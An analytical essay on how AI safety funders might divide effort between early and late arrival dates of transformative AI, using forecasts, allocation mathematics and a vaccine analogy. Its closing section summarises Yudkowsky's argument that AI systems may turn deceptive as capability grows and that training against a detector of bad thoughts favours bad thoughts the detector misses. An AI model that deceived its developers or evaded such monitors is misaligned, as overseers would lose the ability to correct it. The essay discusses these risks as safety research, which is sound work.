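# When concentrating AI safety effort on one arrival date beats spreading it

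## Arrival dates, effort and diminishing returns

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Estimates of when it will first arrive are called AI timelines. AI safety is the field of technical and policy work that tries to make that arrival go well, above all by keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The field has limited money and few trained people, and much of its work is useful only if AI arrives within a certain span of years. Funders and researchers therefore have to decide how to divide their effort between preparing for an early arrival and preparing for a late one. The usual advice is to spread the effort, on the assumption that each further unit devoted to one date contributes less to success than the unit before it, but this assumption can fail.

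### How wide the forecasts are

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay of March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord counts AI as transformative once it could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. He sets the threshold there because work that matures after that point will probably meet heavy disruption. His median date is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from roughly 2029 to 2126.

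Ord thinks everyone should hold a distribution of about this shape, because well-informed people disagree and anyone with a narrow forecast must believe that none of the others has better judgement. Individual forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a prominent forecaster of short timelines. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. His forecast gives a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later than that. Each of these periods, with its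 probability, is an arrival-date scenario.

Later forecasts from 2026 have moved earlier but remain wide. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI for which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Their medians lay between November 2027 and January 2030. Although the three worked together on one model, their 90th percentiles differed by about forty years, with Kokotajlo at April 2030, Halstead at January 2050 and Lifland at October 2070.

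Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Largely because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also put the chance that AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In March, Kokotajlo had given a 10 per cent chance of reaching much the same milestone by some point in 2027.

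Tadepalli (2026), however, objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR measured the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to mastery of fields where data are slow to collect. Tadepalli also distrusts the informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to twelve times faster with AI. OpenAI's researchers estimated how much computing power or headcount they would give up to keep the newest models, and he calculates that their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes a position in between and considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it would fail should the crucial events come later.

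Broader surveys give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey conducted in April and May, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median year for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other kinds of question, was 2047.

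The panel's dates deserve somewhat less weight. Its definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the panel has also underestimated near-term progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, and one model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had also underestimated progress, as had AI experts to a lesser degree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that survey answers vary substantially with the wording of the question, and that no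 expert has a track record at predicting this particular event.

The chance of late arrival is still not negligible. The November forecast by Lifland's team assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the team's members want one. If companies or governments hold development back, arrival will be delayed for political reasons even if the technical forecast was right. So a planner at the end of 2026 still faces at least two plausible scenarios.

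### Effort aimed at a date

Some safety work is most valuable if transformative AI arrives early. For example, a team inside one of today's AI companies might build tools for monitoring the company's current models. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it will probably come from one of the same companies and use similar technology, and the tools will already be in place. If it arrives in 2035, much of that may have changed. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before his essay, and that a burst bubble may have removed today's leading firms by 2035.

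Founding a research field has the opposite profile. It produces little that anyone could use in an emergency for the first few years, and its returns come from students who train other students. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out. If transformative AI had arrived two years after that meeting, most of the effort would have been wasted.

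On Ord's numbers, the chance of being too late reduces a project's value less than people tend to suppose. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. The November forecasts give an even chance that transformative AI arrives before the book has its effect, so for someone who accepts them, the book keeps only half its value.

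Money or time spent on work of either sort is targeted effort. Most of it has some use in at least one other scenario. For example, researchers might still learn something in 2040 from monitoring tools built for the models of 2026. The share of the effort that remains useful at another date is its transfer. Transfer can be negative. If safety advocates stake their reputation on an early date and it passes without the arrival they predicted, people may treat their ideas as discredited in the years when a late arrival would make those ideas necessary. Forethought's essay lists this among the drawbacks of talking as if one date were certain. Setting transfer at zero keeps the arithmetic below simple, and is the case where the choice between dates matters most.

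### Success curves

A success curve shows how the chance that the AI transition goes well in one scenario depends on the total effort that scenario has received. Its slope is the marginal return, which is how much one more unit of effort raises that chance. Returns are diminishing when each unit adds less than the one before, which flattens the curve, and increasing when each unit adds more, which steepens it. The figures here are invented to show the two shapes.

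| Units of effort | Chance of success, diminishing returns | Added by last unit | Chance of success, increasing returns | Added by last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| 1 | 40% | 40 points | 5% | 5 points |
| 2 | 60% | 20 points | 15% | 10 points |
| 3 | 70% | 10 points | 35% | 20 points |
| 4 | 75% | 5 points | 75% | 40 points |

Suppose a funder has four units to spend, thinks early and late arrival equally likely, and faces diminishing returns in both scenarios. Spending two units on each date gives a 60 per cent chance of success whichever date is correct. Spending all four on one date gives a 75 per cent chance if the funder has guessed right and zero if it has guessed wrong, an average of 37.5 per cent. Splitting is better because the third and fourth units on one date add only 15 percentage points, while the same two units would add 60 if spent on the other date.

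Under the general rule, a funder should weight the marginal return at each date by the probability of that scenario, and move effort towards the date with the higher weighted return. With diminishing returns, each move lowers the return at the date that gains effort and raises it at the date that loses effort. The funder should stop when the two weighted returns are equal, which usually leaves some effort on both dates.

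### Cotton-Barratt's two models

The fullest early treatment of the question for AI is *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), a technical report by Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It compares an "AI-soon" problem, S, in which human-level AI arrives within twenty years, with an "AI-later" problem, L, in which it arrives in twenty to seventy years. Almost everyone at the time thought L was far more likely, and Cotton-Barratt asked whether that was enough reason to favour late work.

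The value v of one more unit of work on a problem is the probability p of facing that problem, multiplied by the chance m that the extra unit solves it:

v(S) = p(S) × m(S) and v(L) = p(L) × m(L)

To estimate m, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, a natural assumption when a problem's difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic curve every doubling of effort adds the same amount. The marginal return is then proportional to 1/r, where r is all the effort the problem will have received by the time someone needs the answer. The thousandth researcher adds a tenth of what the hundredth did. Work done today may also be poorly directed, because people cannot yet see what will matter, so a factor n adjusts for how relevant present work is. Putting n/r in place of m and dividing one value by the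 other gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The first term, relative probability, favoured work on late arrival in 2015. The other two could favour work on early arrival. People see near problems more clearly. A problem with a distant deadline will also receive decades of work from others, so one more unit of work now is a smaller share of the total, whereas only people working today can do anything about an early arrival.

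Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each term from colleagues at the institute. The medians were 0.22 for relative probability (early arrival is a bit more than a fifth as likely as late arrival), 1.5 for the relative usefulness of present work, and 10 for relative total effort (the late problem would end up with ten times as much work). Their product is about 3.3, so a unit of early work came out more than three times as valuable as a unit of late work, even though early arrival was much less likely.

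This advantage applies to the next unit of effort, so it doesn't justify putting everything on the early date. As more effort goes to the early problem, r(S) grows and the advantage shrinks. If the other terms stay fixed, it disappears once total early effort has risen about 3.3-fold.

There is a weak point in the calculation, and Cotton-Barratt named it himself: it treats present work as having no influence on how much work others do later. His second model goes to the other extreme and lets work attract more work. Total effort on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have done so far, an amount h. One more unit now raises that total by a fraction 1/h, and under exponential growth the total stays higher by the same fraction until the deadline. On a logarithmic curve a given percentage increase is worth the same at any date. The deadline therefore drops out, and what remains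 is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work by 2015. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, which makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable as early work. Cotton-Barratt thought that the growth assumptions were probably unrealistic and favoured late work, and that the truth was somewhere between the two models.

Individual estimates of relative probability ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, of relative usefulness from 0.5 to 3, and of relative total effort from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest answers together makes work on early arrival about an eighth as valuable as work on late arrival, while multiplying the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable. Nobody gave all the lowest or all the highest answers, but the spread shows that the figure of 3.3 is very uncertain. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of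 work beat the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat an ordinary opportunity in the other. The field probably needed separate efforts for both, with somewhat more attention to early arrival than it was giving at the time.

The estimates are now out of date. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ended in 2035, and Kokotajlo's March figures put 76 per cent of the probability before January 2037. That makes the relative probability roughly 3, compared with the institute's median of 0.22. The growth model favours late work only while this ratio is below one third. With Kokotajlo's figure and the 2015 figure for past work, it favours early work by nearly ten to one. A reader who agrees with the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel would still get a ratio near 0.22, and the model would still favour late work. The formulas still apply,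 as does Cotton-Barratt's caution that their results depend heavily on the logarithm.

### Why a 60/40 belief gives a 60/40 split

Cotton-Barratt's ratio takes other people's effort as given. A cleaner case has one funder, nobody else working, and equally useful work on both dates. The usefulness term is then 1, and the next unit is worth the same on either date when

p(S)/p(L) × r(L)/r(S) = 1, that is, when r(S)/r(L) = p(S)/p(L)

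Effort should be divided in proportion to the probability of each arrival date. A funder who gives early arrival a 60 per cent chance and late arrival 40 per cent, and who can pay 100 researchers, should put 60 on early work and 40 on late work. The marginal return, weighted by probability, is then 0.6/60 for early work and 0.4/40 for late work, which are equal. If the split were 70 and 30, the returns would be 0.6/70 and 0.4/30, and the next researcher would do about one and a half times as much good on late work as on early work.

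The rule is forgiving near its optimum and harsh far from it. Say that a tenfold increase in effort adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success in either scenario. A funder with 60/40 beliefs who splits the researchers evenly loses about 0.2 of a point against the best allocation. One who splits them 90 to 10 loses 2.7 points, and at 99 to 1 the loss is about 10. The logarithm is at its steepest where effort is scarcest, so leaving any live scenario with almost nothing is the expensive mistake. (The curve cannot be right all the way down, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no chance of success is lower than nil. It can only describe a middle range of effort.)

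If each unit adds more than the last, as on the right-hand side of the table, the funder with four units does better to put them all on one date. Two units on each date give a 15 per cent chance of success, while all four on one date give 75 per cent half the time, or 37.5 per cent on average. Splitting therefore gives up more than half the chance of success, even though the funder's beliefs, the budget and the 75 per cent chance from putting all four units on the right date are the same as before. The only difference is how much each unit adds on the way from zero to 75 per cent.

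## When putting everything on one arrival date is optimal

In the four-unit example, returns either only diminished or only increased. A real success curve may do both. A real funder also thinks some arrival dates are likelier than others, and other people are working on the same problems. A short model that accounts for all of this gives the exact conditions under which a corner allocation, which puts the whole budget on one date, beats a split.

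### The model and its conditions

Number the arrival-date scenarios 1, 2, 3 and so on. In scenario i the funder spends xᵢ, other people contribute oᵢ, and the success curve Fᵢ converts the total into a chance of success. Each scenario has a weight wᵢ, which is its probability multiplied by the value of success if it turns out to be the real one. With a budget B, the funder chooses the amounts that maximise

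w₁F₁(x₁ + o₁) + w₂F₂(x₂ + o₂) + …, where x₁ + x₂ + … = B and no amount is negative.

Operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, has a standard problem of this form. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) describes an agent who divides resources among risky projects, each with a value and a chance of success that depends on what it receives. Those projects can all succeed together, whereas only one arrival date will come true, but the expected value is the same sum in both cases. If success is equally valuable in every scenario, that sum is the overall chance that the transition goes well. Because there are only two possible outcomes, even a cautious funder wants to maximize that chance, so risk aversion is no reason to split resources across dates.

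Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes a timeline's probability from its leverage, which is the impact that effort would have if that timeline were the real one. In the model, the leverage of a grant of size x is the value of success multiplied by F(o + x) − F(o), so it depends on the size of the grant as well as the date. For example, one researcher may have almost no leverage in a scenario where fifty would have a lot.

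If the best allocation gives some effort to both scenario 1 and scenario 2, the earlier rule of equal weighted returns becomes w₁F₁′ = w₂F₂′, where F′ is the slope of a scenario's curve at the total effort it receives. If the allocation gives a scenario nothing, that scenario's weighted slope, measured at the amount of effort other people supply, must be no higher than this common value.

Putting everything on one date can therefore be optimal even with diminishing returns, if the funder thinks that date is much more likely than the other. In the earlier table of diminishing returns, the first unit on a date adds 40 percentage points and the fourth adds 5. A funder with four units should put them all on early arrival only if it is more than eight times as likely as late arrival, a probability above 89 per cent.

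Equal slopes do not guarantee a good allocation. With even beliefs and the table's increasing returns, the slopes match when each date has two units, yet that is the worst possible division. To see why, move a small amount of effort ε from scenario 1 to scenario 2. The total changes by approximately

ε(w₂F₂′ − w₁F₁′) + ½ε²(w₁F₁″ + w₂F₂″).

Here F″ is the rate at which the slope changes. It is positive where returns increase (F is convex) and negative where they diminish (F is concave). When the weighted slopes are equal, the first term is zero. Since ε² is positive whichever way the effort moves, the allocation can be a maximum only if w₁F₁″ + w₂F₂″ is zero or less. If both funded scenarios have increasing returns, this sum is positive, and the funder gains by moving effort in either direction.

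So at an optimum, at most one funded scenario can be on the convex part of its curve, and that curve must bend upward no more strongly than the curve of any other funded scenario bends downward. If every curve is convex over the whole range the budget can reach, no split meets these conditions, and the best allocation puts the whole budget on one arrival date.

Both conditions compare an allocation only with its near neighbours. To find the best allocation overall, a funder has to list those that meet both conditions and compare their totals. The result depends on the shape of the curve.

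### Nearly constant returns

Suppose the chance of success in each scenario is proportional to effort raised to a power a, with nobody else contributing. Returns diminish whenever a is below 1. Setting the weighted slopes equal gives

x(S)/x(L) = (p(S)/p(L))^(1/(1 − a)).

As a approaches zero, the exponent approaches 1, and the optimal split of effort approaches the ratio of the probabilities. As a approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, so even a small difference in probability leads to a large difference in effort. The table is for a funder who assigns a 60 per cent probability to early arrival and 40 per cent to late arrival. The last two columns show how much of the best achievable chance of success the funder loses by following a simpler policy.

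| Power a | Best share for early arrival | Lost by putting everything on early arrival | Lost by splitting 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 13% |

At a = 0.9, doubling the effort multiplies the chance of success by 1.87, so returns still diminish, but the funder should put 98 per cent of the budget on a date that is only somewhat more likely than the other. Almost complete concentration can therefore be optimal without increasing returns, as long as returns diminish slowly over the range the budget covers. A funder with stronger beliefs should also concentrate when returns diminish faster. At a = 0.5, a funder who thinks early arrival is 75 per cent likely should give it 90 per cent of the money.

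The small share of effort left on the unlikely date is partly an artefact of the power curve. When the exponent a is below 1, the curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the first unit of effort on any date always looks worthwhile. When a = 1, the slope is the same everywhere, and putting all effort on the likelier date is exactly optimal. This is still optimal when a is above 1, because returns then increase.

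### A threshold of known size

Some problems may yield nothing until they have received a certain amount of effort, the threshold D, and then be solved. Suppose the funder has 100 units, the same 60/40 beliefs and a threshold that is identical in both scenarios. (If nobody knows how large D is, the step becomes a slope and the answer can change.)

| Case | All on early arrival | 50 units on each date | Best allocation |
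|---|---|---|---|
| D = 40 | 0.6 | 1 | At least 40 on each date, for 1 |
| D = 80 | 0.6 | 0 | At least 80 on early arrival, for 0.6 |
| D = 120 | 0 | 0 | None succeeds |
| D = 80, others add 60 to late arrival | 0.6 | 0.4 | 80 early and 20 late, for 1 |

Concentration is strictly best only in the middle range, where the budget covers one threshold but not two. With D = 40, a funder who backs a single date gives up a 40 per cent chance of success and gains nothing in return. With D = 120, the allocation makes no difference. With D = 80, the even split is certain to fail, but the marginal test does not reveal this, because with 50 units on each date, one more unit achieves nothing on either. Someone who always moves the next researcher to the better-looking date would therefore never leave the even split.

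The last row has the same budget, beliefs and threshold as the second and differs only in what other people contribute. With 60 units arriving from elsewhere in the late scenario, late arrival needs 20 more and early arrival needs 80, so the funder can cover both exactly. If others contributed only 50 units, the two scenarios would need 110 from the funder, who would have to choose between them again. If others contributed 80 or more, they would solve the late problem without help, and the funder could put everything on early arrival. As other people contribute more, the best policy therefore goes from putting everything on one date to splitting, and then back to putting everything on one date.

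That sensitivity matters in practice. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt's colleagues expected the late problem to receive about ten times as much total work as the early one. If something like that still holds, outside effort is more likely to have met most of the threshold in the late scenario.

With more than two dates, the funder has to find the combination that fits the budget and has the highest total probability. Suppose three dates have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent and need 60, 50 and 50 units of funding. A budget of 100 can fully fund the second and third dates, for a 60 per cent chance of success. Funding the most likely date first leaves 40 units, too few for either of the others, so the chance stays at 40 per cent. Concentration here means fully funding some dates and giving nothing to the rest, which can include the most likely date.

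An example in the same paper by Udell and Boyd shows how badly an even spread can do. Translated to arrival dates, it might have ten equally likely periods, each needing 10 units of money, and a budget of 99 units. Dividing the money equally gives each period 9.9 units, which is too little for any of them. Fully funding nine periods gives a 90 per cent chance of success.

### An S-shaped curve

A hard threshold is an extreme case. On an S-shaped curve the first units accomplish little, the middle ones a lot, and the last ones little again. One such curve is

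F(x) = x²/(x² + 2500),

on which 10 units give a 4 per cent chance of success, 50 units give 50 per cent and 100 units give 80 per cent. Returns increase up to the inflection point, at about 29 units, and diminish after it.

If the two dates are equally likely and nobody else contributes, putting the whole budget on one date gives a chance of success of half F(B), and splitting it evenly gives F(B/2). For this curve, no other division can beat both. At a budget of 50 units, concentrating gives a 25 per cent chance and splitting gives 20 per cent. At 100 units, concentrating gives 40 per cent and splitting gives 50 per cent. The two are equal when B² = 5000, a budget of about 71 units, where each gives a one in three chance. Below that budget, a funder who doesn't know which date is likelier should still choose one, at random if necessary.

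Concentrating is best over a wider range when beliefs about the arrival date are uneven. With 70/30 beliefs and 100 units, putting everything on the likelier date gives a success probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Splitting the units 70/30 gives 0.54, and splitting them evenly gives 0.50. The advantage over the 70/30 split is under two percentage points, much less than the 60 points at stake under a threshold of 80. On a smooth S-curve, the choice between concentrating and splitting can be close.

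The corner on this curve also passes the marginal test at every budget, even those where it is the wrong choice. The curve is flat at zero, so the first unit moved to an unfunded date accomplishes almost nothing. With even beliefs and 100 units, the corner gives a 40 per cent chance of success. If a funder starts there and moves effort to the other date, the chance is slightly lower until a little over nine units have moved, then rises above 40 per cent and reaches 50 per cent at the even split. A funder who has always worked on one date and tries the other with a small pilot grant could easily conclude that the other date is hopeless.

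### Break-even scale

On the same curve, 10 units add an average of 0.4 percentage points of success each, 50 units add 1 point each, and 100 units add 0.8 points each. The break-even scale is the number of units at which this average is highest, here 50. On a graph, it is where a straight line from the start of the curve just touches the curve. At that point, the next unit adds exactly the average of the units before it. Beyond that point, each unit adds less than the average and pulls it down.

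The break-even scale becomes a minimum grant when effort has a fixed value elsewhere, for example because the funder could spend the money on preventing pandemics. In their 2011 conference paper *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, Srivastava and Bullo analyse the equivalent case of an S-shaped return minus a constant penalty per unit of effort. Their motivating example is a security operator who watches many camera feeds and whose chance of judging each one correctly follows an S-curve in the time spent on it. They prove that the best amount of effort is either zero or the larger of the two points where the slope of the return equals the penalty. As the penalty rises, the best amount shrinks gradually to the break-even scale, then drops straight to zero.

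Suppose a unit of effort would do as much good elsewhere as 0.4 of a percentage point of success in the AI transition. With 70/30 beliefs, early arrival returns 0.7 of a point per unit at its break-even scale, so it should receive funding until its weighted slope falls to 0.4, at about 75 units. Late arrival returns at most 0.3 of a point per unit and should get nothing. Probability determines whether a date is worth funding, but it does not change the break-even scale, which is 50 units for both dates. Giving late arrival a token 10 units because it seems unlikely is therefore a mistake, regardless of how much good the effort would do elsewhere.

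If the whole budget has to go to AI safety, the money has no alternative use, so the break-even scale of 50 units is a target rather than a strict minimum. With two equally likely dates and a budget of 80 units, the best allocation is 40 on each. For any number of identical curves with equal weights, Srivastava and Bullo show that the best approach is to fund m of them equally, choosing m to maximise m × F(B/m). On the curve used here, one date is best up to a budget of 71 units, two up to 122 and three up to 173. The amount per funded date moves above and below 50, but gets closer to it as the budget grows. With ten equally likely periods and 100 units, funding two periods gives a 10 per cent chance of success, funding one gives 8 per cent, and spreading the money over all ten gives less than 4 per cent.

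The funder's break-even grant is smaller when other people already contribute to a scenario. It falls from 50 units to 31 if they contribute 10, and to 14 if they contribute 20. Once they contribute more than 29 units, the scenario is past its inflection point, so the funder faces only diminishing returns and any amount may be worth giving. An S-shaped curve therefore supports concentration only when total effort, including everyone else's, is still near the bottom of the curve.

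### Results for many S-curves

Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, study the general problem, in which the S-shaped curves (sigmoids) can all differ. Their method replaces the early part of each curve with a straight line up to the break-even scale, as if effort produced success at the best average rate from the first unit. This replacement makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper limit on what any allocation can achieve. The method then corrects the answer wherever the effort allocated to a curve falls on a part of the line that lies above the real curve.

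In one of Udell and Boyd's tests, a bidder with a limited budget bids on 36 goods, and the chance of winning each good is an S-shaped function of the bid. After solving 17 simplified problems, their program came within 0.01 of the best possible total. For nearly every good, the optimal bid was either the minimum or an amount on the concave part of the curve. Udell and Boyd regard this as a general feature of allocation problems, in which it is best either to exploit the steep part of an item's curve fully or to give up on that item.

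Their work on duality gaps limits the error the S-shape can cause. With a single budget, the simplified problem has a solution that falls short of the true optimum by at most the value of one project, however many projects there are. That limit is two percentage points for fifty equally likely periods, but 60 points for two arrival dates with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, which is too loose to help much in choosing between them. The solution is itself concentrated, with at most one date receiving a partial amount, and an even spread over fifty periods can still fail completely.

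*Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives* (Fravel, Hildebrand and Travis, 2022) reaches similar results for a problem in American redistricting. Its curve gives the chance that a district elects a Black representative, given the share of the district's voters who are Black. When all the districts have the same symmetrical S-curve, some optimal plan uses at most three values for that share: zero, the maximum, and one value in between. The break-even scale also appears in the proof, as the point where a line from the start of the curve is tangent to it.

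Agrali and Geunes (2009) proved in *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions* that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. One of their examples was advertising, where a small campaign may go unnoticed and a very large one saturates its audience. The difficulty hardly matters for a handful of arrival dates, because a funder can check every combination.

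### When a small change in belief moves the whole budget

With a threshold of 80 and a budget of 100, a funder should put everything on early arrival if they think it has a 51 per cent chance, and everything on late arrival if they think early arrival has a 49 per cent chance. Compromise fails because no split of the budget can meet the threshold for both dates. A trivial piece of news about timelines can therefore redirect the entire budget.

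A small change in probability can also shift the best allocation from a split to putting everything on one date. On the S-curve with 100 units, someone who gives early arrival a 65 per cent chance should allocate about 67 units to early arrival and 33 to late. At 66 per cent, the best allocation is all 100 units to early arrival.

Choosing the wrong allocation near such a jump lowers the chance of success only slightly. For any fixed allocation, the overall chance of success changes linearly with the probability of early arrival. The best allocation changes where two of these lines cross, and there both allocations are equally good. In the threshold example, staying with late arrival after its probability has fallen to 49 per cent lowers the chance of success by two percentage points. In the S-curve example, concentrating at 65 per cent lowers it by 0.4 of a point, and splitting at 66 per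 cent lowers it by less than 0.1.

The loss from backing the less likely date grows as the probabilities move away from the point where the best choice switches. For a planner whose early scenario ends in 2027 and whose two scenarios have the same threshold and value, that point is 50 per cent, where either date is equally good. The November forecast by Lifland's team put the chance that AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. At either end of that range, backing the less likely date lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points. A planner whose estimate rose from 10 to 65 per cent would therefore be making a large mistake by leaving the budget on the later date.

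### Scarce vaccine

The same mathematics applies to dividing scarce vaccine among several populations. Keeling and Shattock (2012), in *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine*, modelled two separate communities of 100,000 and 200,000 people to find the division of doses that would minimise total infections. With a small stockpile, all of it should go to the smaller community. Once that community has enough to prevent an outbreak, extra doses should go to the larger one. At a certain stockpile size, the best policy abruptly switches to giving every dose to the larger community.

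Duijzer, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-optimal vaccine allocation over multiple populations*, explain the reversals. Vaccination protects the people who receive it and, by slowing the epidemic, some who don't. This indirect protection follows an S-curve at first, with each dose adding more than the last until coverage is fairly high. Later it declines because few unvaccinated people remain to benefit. In their model, each infected person initially infects two others. With 1 per cent of people already infected, the benefit per dose peaks when about 42 per cent of susceptible people have been vaccinated. This is the population's break-even scale, and it is below the 49 per cent at which indirect protection is greatest.

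They computed the best division among three separate populations of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 people. The last column compares the indirect protection from that division with the indirect protection from equal coverage in every population.

| Doses | Population of 10,000 | Population of 20,000 | Population of 40,000 | Gain in indirect protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
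| 5,000 | 4,200 | 800 | 0 | 17% |
| 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 21% |
| 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 | 13% |
| 25,000 | 0 | 8,200 | 16,800 | 2% |
| 30,000 | 4,100 | 8,500 | 17,400 | 0.07% |

The break-even scales of the three populations are roughly 4,000, 8,000 and 16,500 doses, and the best policy is to supply whichever combination the stockpile fits most closely. A stockpile of 8,000 doses almost exactly matches the middle population. With 30,000 doses, all three populations can reach their break-even scale, so concentration has little benefit.

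At 5,000 doses, the 800 left over go to a population where they cover only 4 per cent of people, which is well within the convex part of its curve. The second-order condition permits one funded population on the convex part, and Duijzer and colleagues prove that no optimal allocation has more. Srivastava and Bullo's claim that every funded item lies past its inflection point is therefore slightly too strong.

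The 21 per cent figure overstates the advantage of concentration because it counts only the people whom the vaccine protects indirectly, 3,512 against 2,893. The 8,000 people who receive a dose are safe under either policy. With them included, concentration spares 11,512 people instead of 10,893, a gain of just under 6 per cent. In *Dose-Optimal Vaccine Allocation over Multiple Populations* (2018), the published version of the research, Westerink-Duijzer, van Jaarsveld and colleagues still advise policymakers to choose a subset of populations, since one dose "may be a drop in the ocean" while many together can save a population.

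Small stockpiles go to the smallest population because larger ones, though they carry more weight in the total, also need more doses. Arrival dates differ in that a higher probability gives a date more weight without increasing the work it needs, so a funder with a small budget should normally back the more likely date.

Concentration also depends on little infection passing between the populations. When Duijzer and colleagues set transmission between populations at 1 per cent of the rate within them, the reversals remained. At 5 per cent they occurred only for fairly small stockpiles, and at 10 per cent they disappeared, although small stockpiles still went to only some of the populations. Keeling and Shattock likewise found that the best division became more even as they added contact between communities and differences in risk within them. For arrival dates, the equivalent of infection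 passing between populations is the transfer of effort from one date to another.

Joshi, Rumpler and colleagues are more sceptical still in *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics* (2023). They compared the best division of vaccine doses between two populations with every other possible division. Where unequal shares were best, their advantage over shares proportional to population was often small, and smallest when doses were very scarce. In more realistic settings, the advantage could disappear or reverse. Across a wide range of conditions, proportional shares did about as well as unequal ones or better.

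Their strongest objection to concentrating doses is that planners may not know enough to do it well. If one population already has some immunity from past infection, it needs fewer doses to reach its threshold, and an allocation that overshoots wastes vaccine there while the other population goes without. In their simulations, this mistake produced the most infections. Misjudging how easily the disease spreads could also make a concentrated allocation far worse than the proportional one. For a funder choosing between arrival dates, past immunity corresponds to the work that other people will contribute, and the ease of spread corresponds to the size of the threshold. These are probably harder to estimate than the epidemiological quantities, which can be estimated from blood tests and case counts.

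## Whether alignment has to be solved completely

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, and it is aligned to the extent that it pursues the goals its developers intend. A common argument for concentrating safety effort begins with the danger of getting this only partly right:

1. A partly aligned superintelligence is as bad as an unaligned one.
2. Effort that stops short of a full solution therefore achieves nothing.
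3. Funders should therefore gather their effort on an arrival date for which a full solution is within reach.

If the argument is sound, each success curve is a hard threshold. The argument's other steps depend on the claim about partly aligned systems, and people who work on AI risk disagree sharply about that claim.

### The case for a complete solution

The best-known statement of the claim is *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first published in June 2022. Yudkowsky does not demand perfection and would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He thinks partial work fails because developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone. They can learn from mistakes with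 weaker systems, but not from a mistake that kills everyone. He believes researchers would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to more capable ones. Some problems, such as deception, appear only in capable systems. If deception is typical in how early it appears, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after deception does. Developers can provoke a problem early in a simplified setting and train against it, but he expects this to produce local patches that break once the AI starts thinking in new ways. A rapid gain in capability could break many patches at once. Training against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that the detector misses.

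He also doesn't think that aligning a weak system would be enough. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Someone would then have to use an aligned AI to stop them, and an AI strong enough to do that is strong enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make this case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch, and to a computer system under attack. An attacker looks for an input the designers overlooked, so a flaw that would almost never cause a failure by accident can still cause one.

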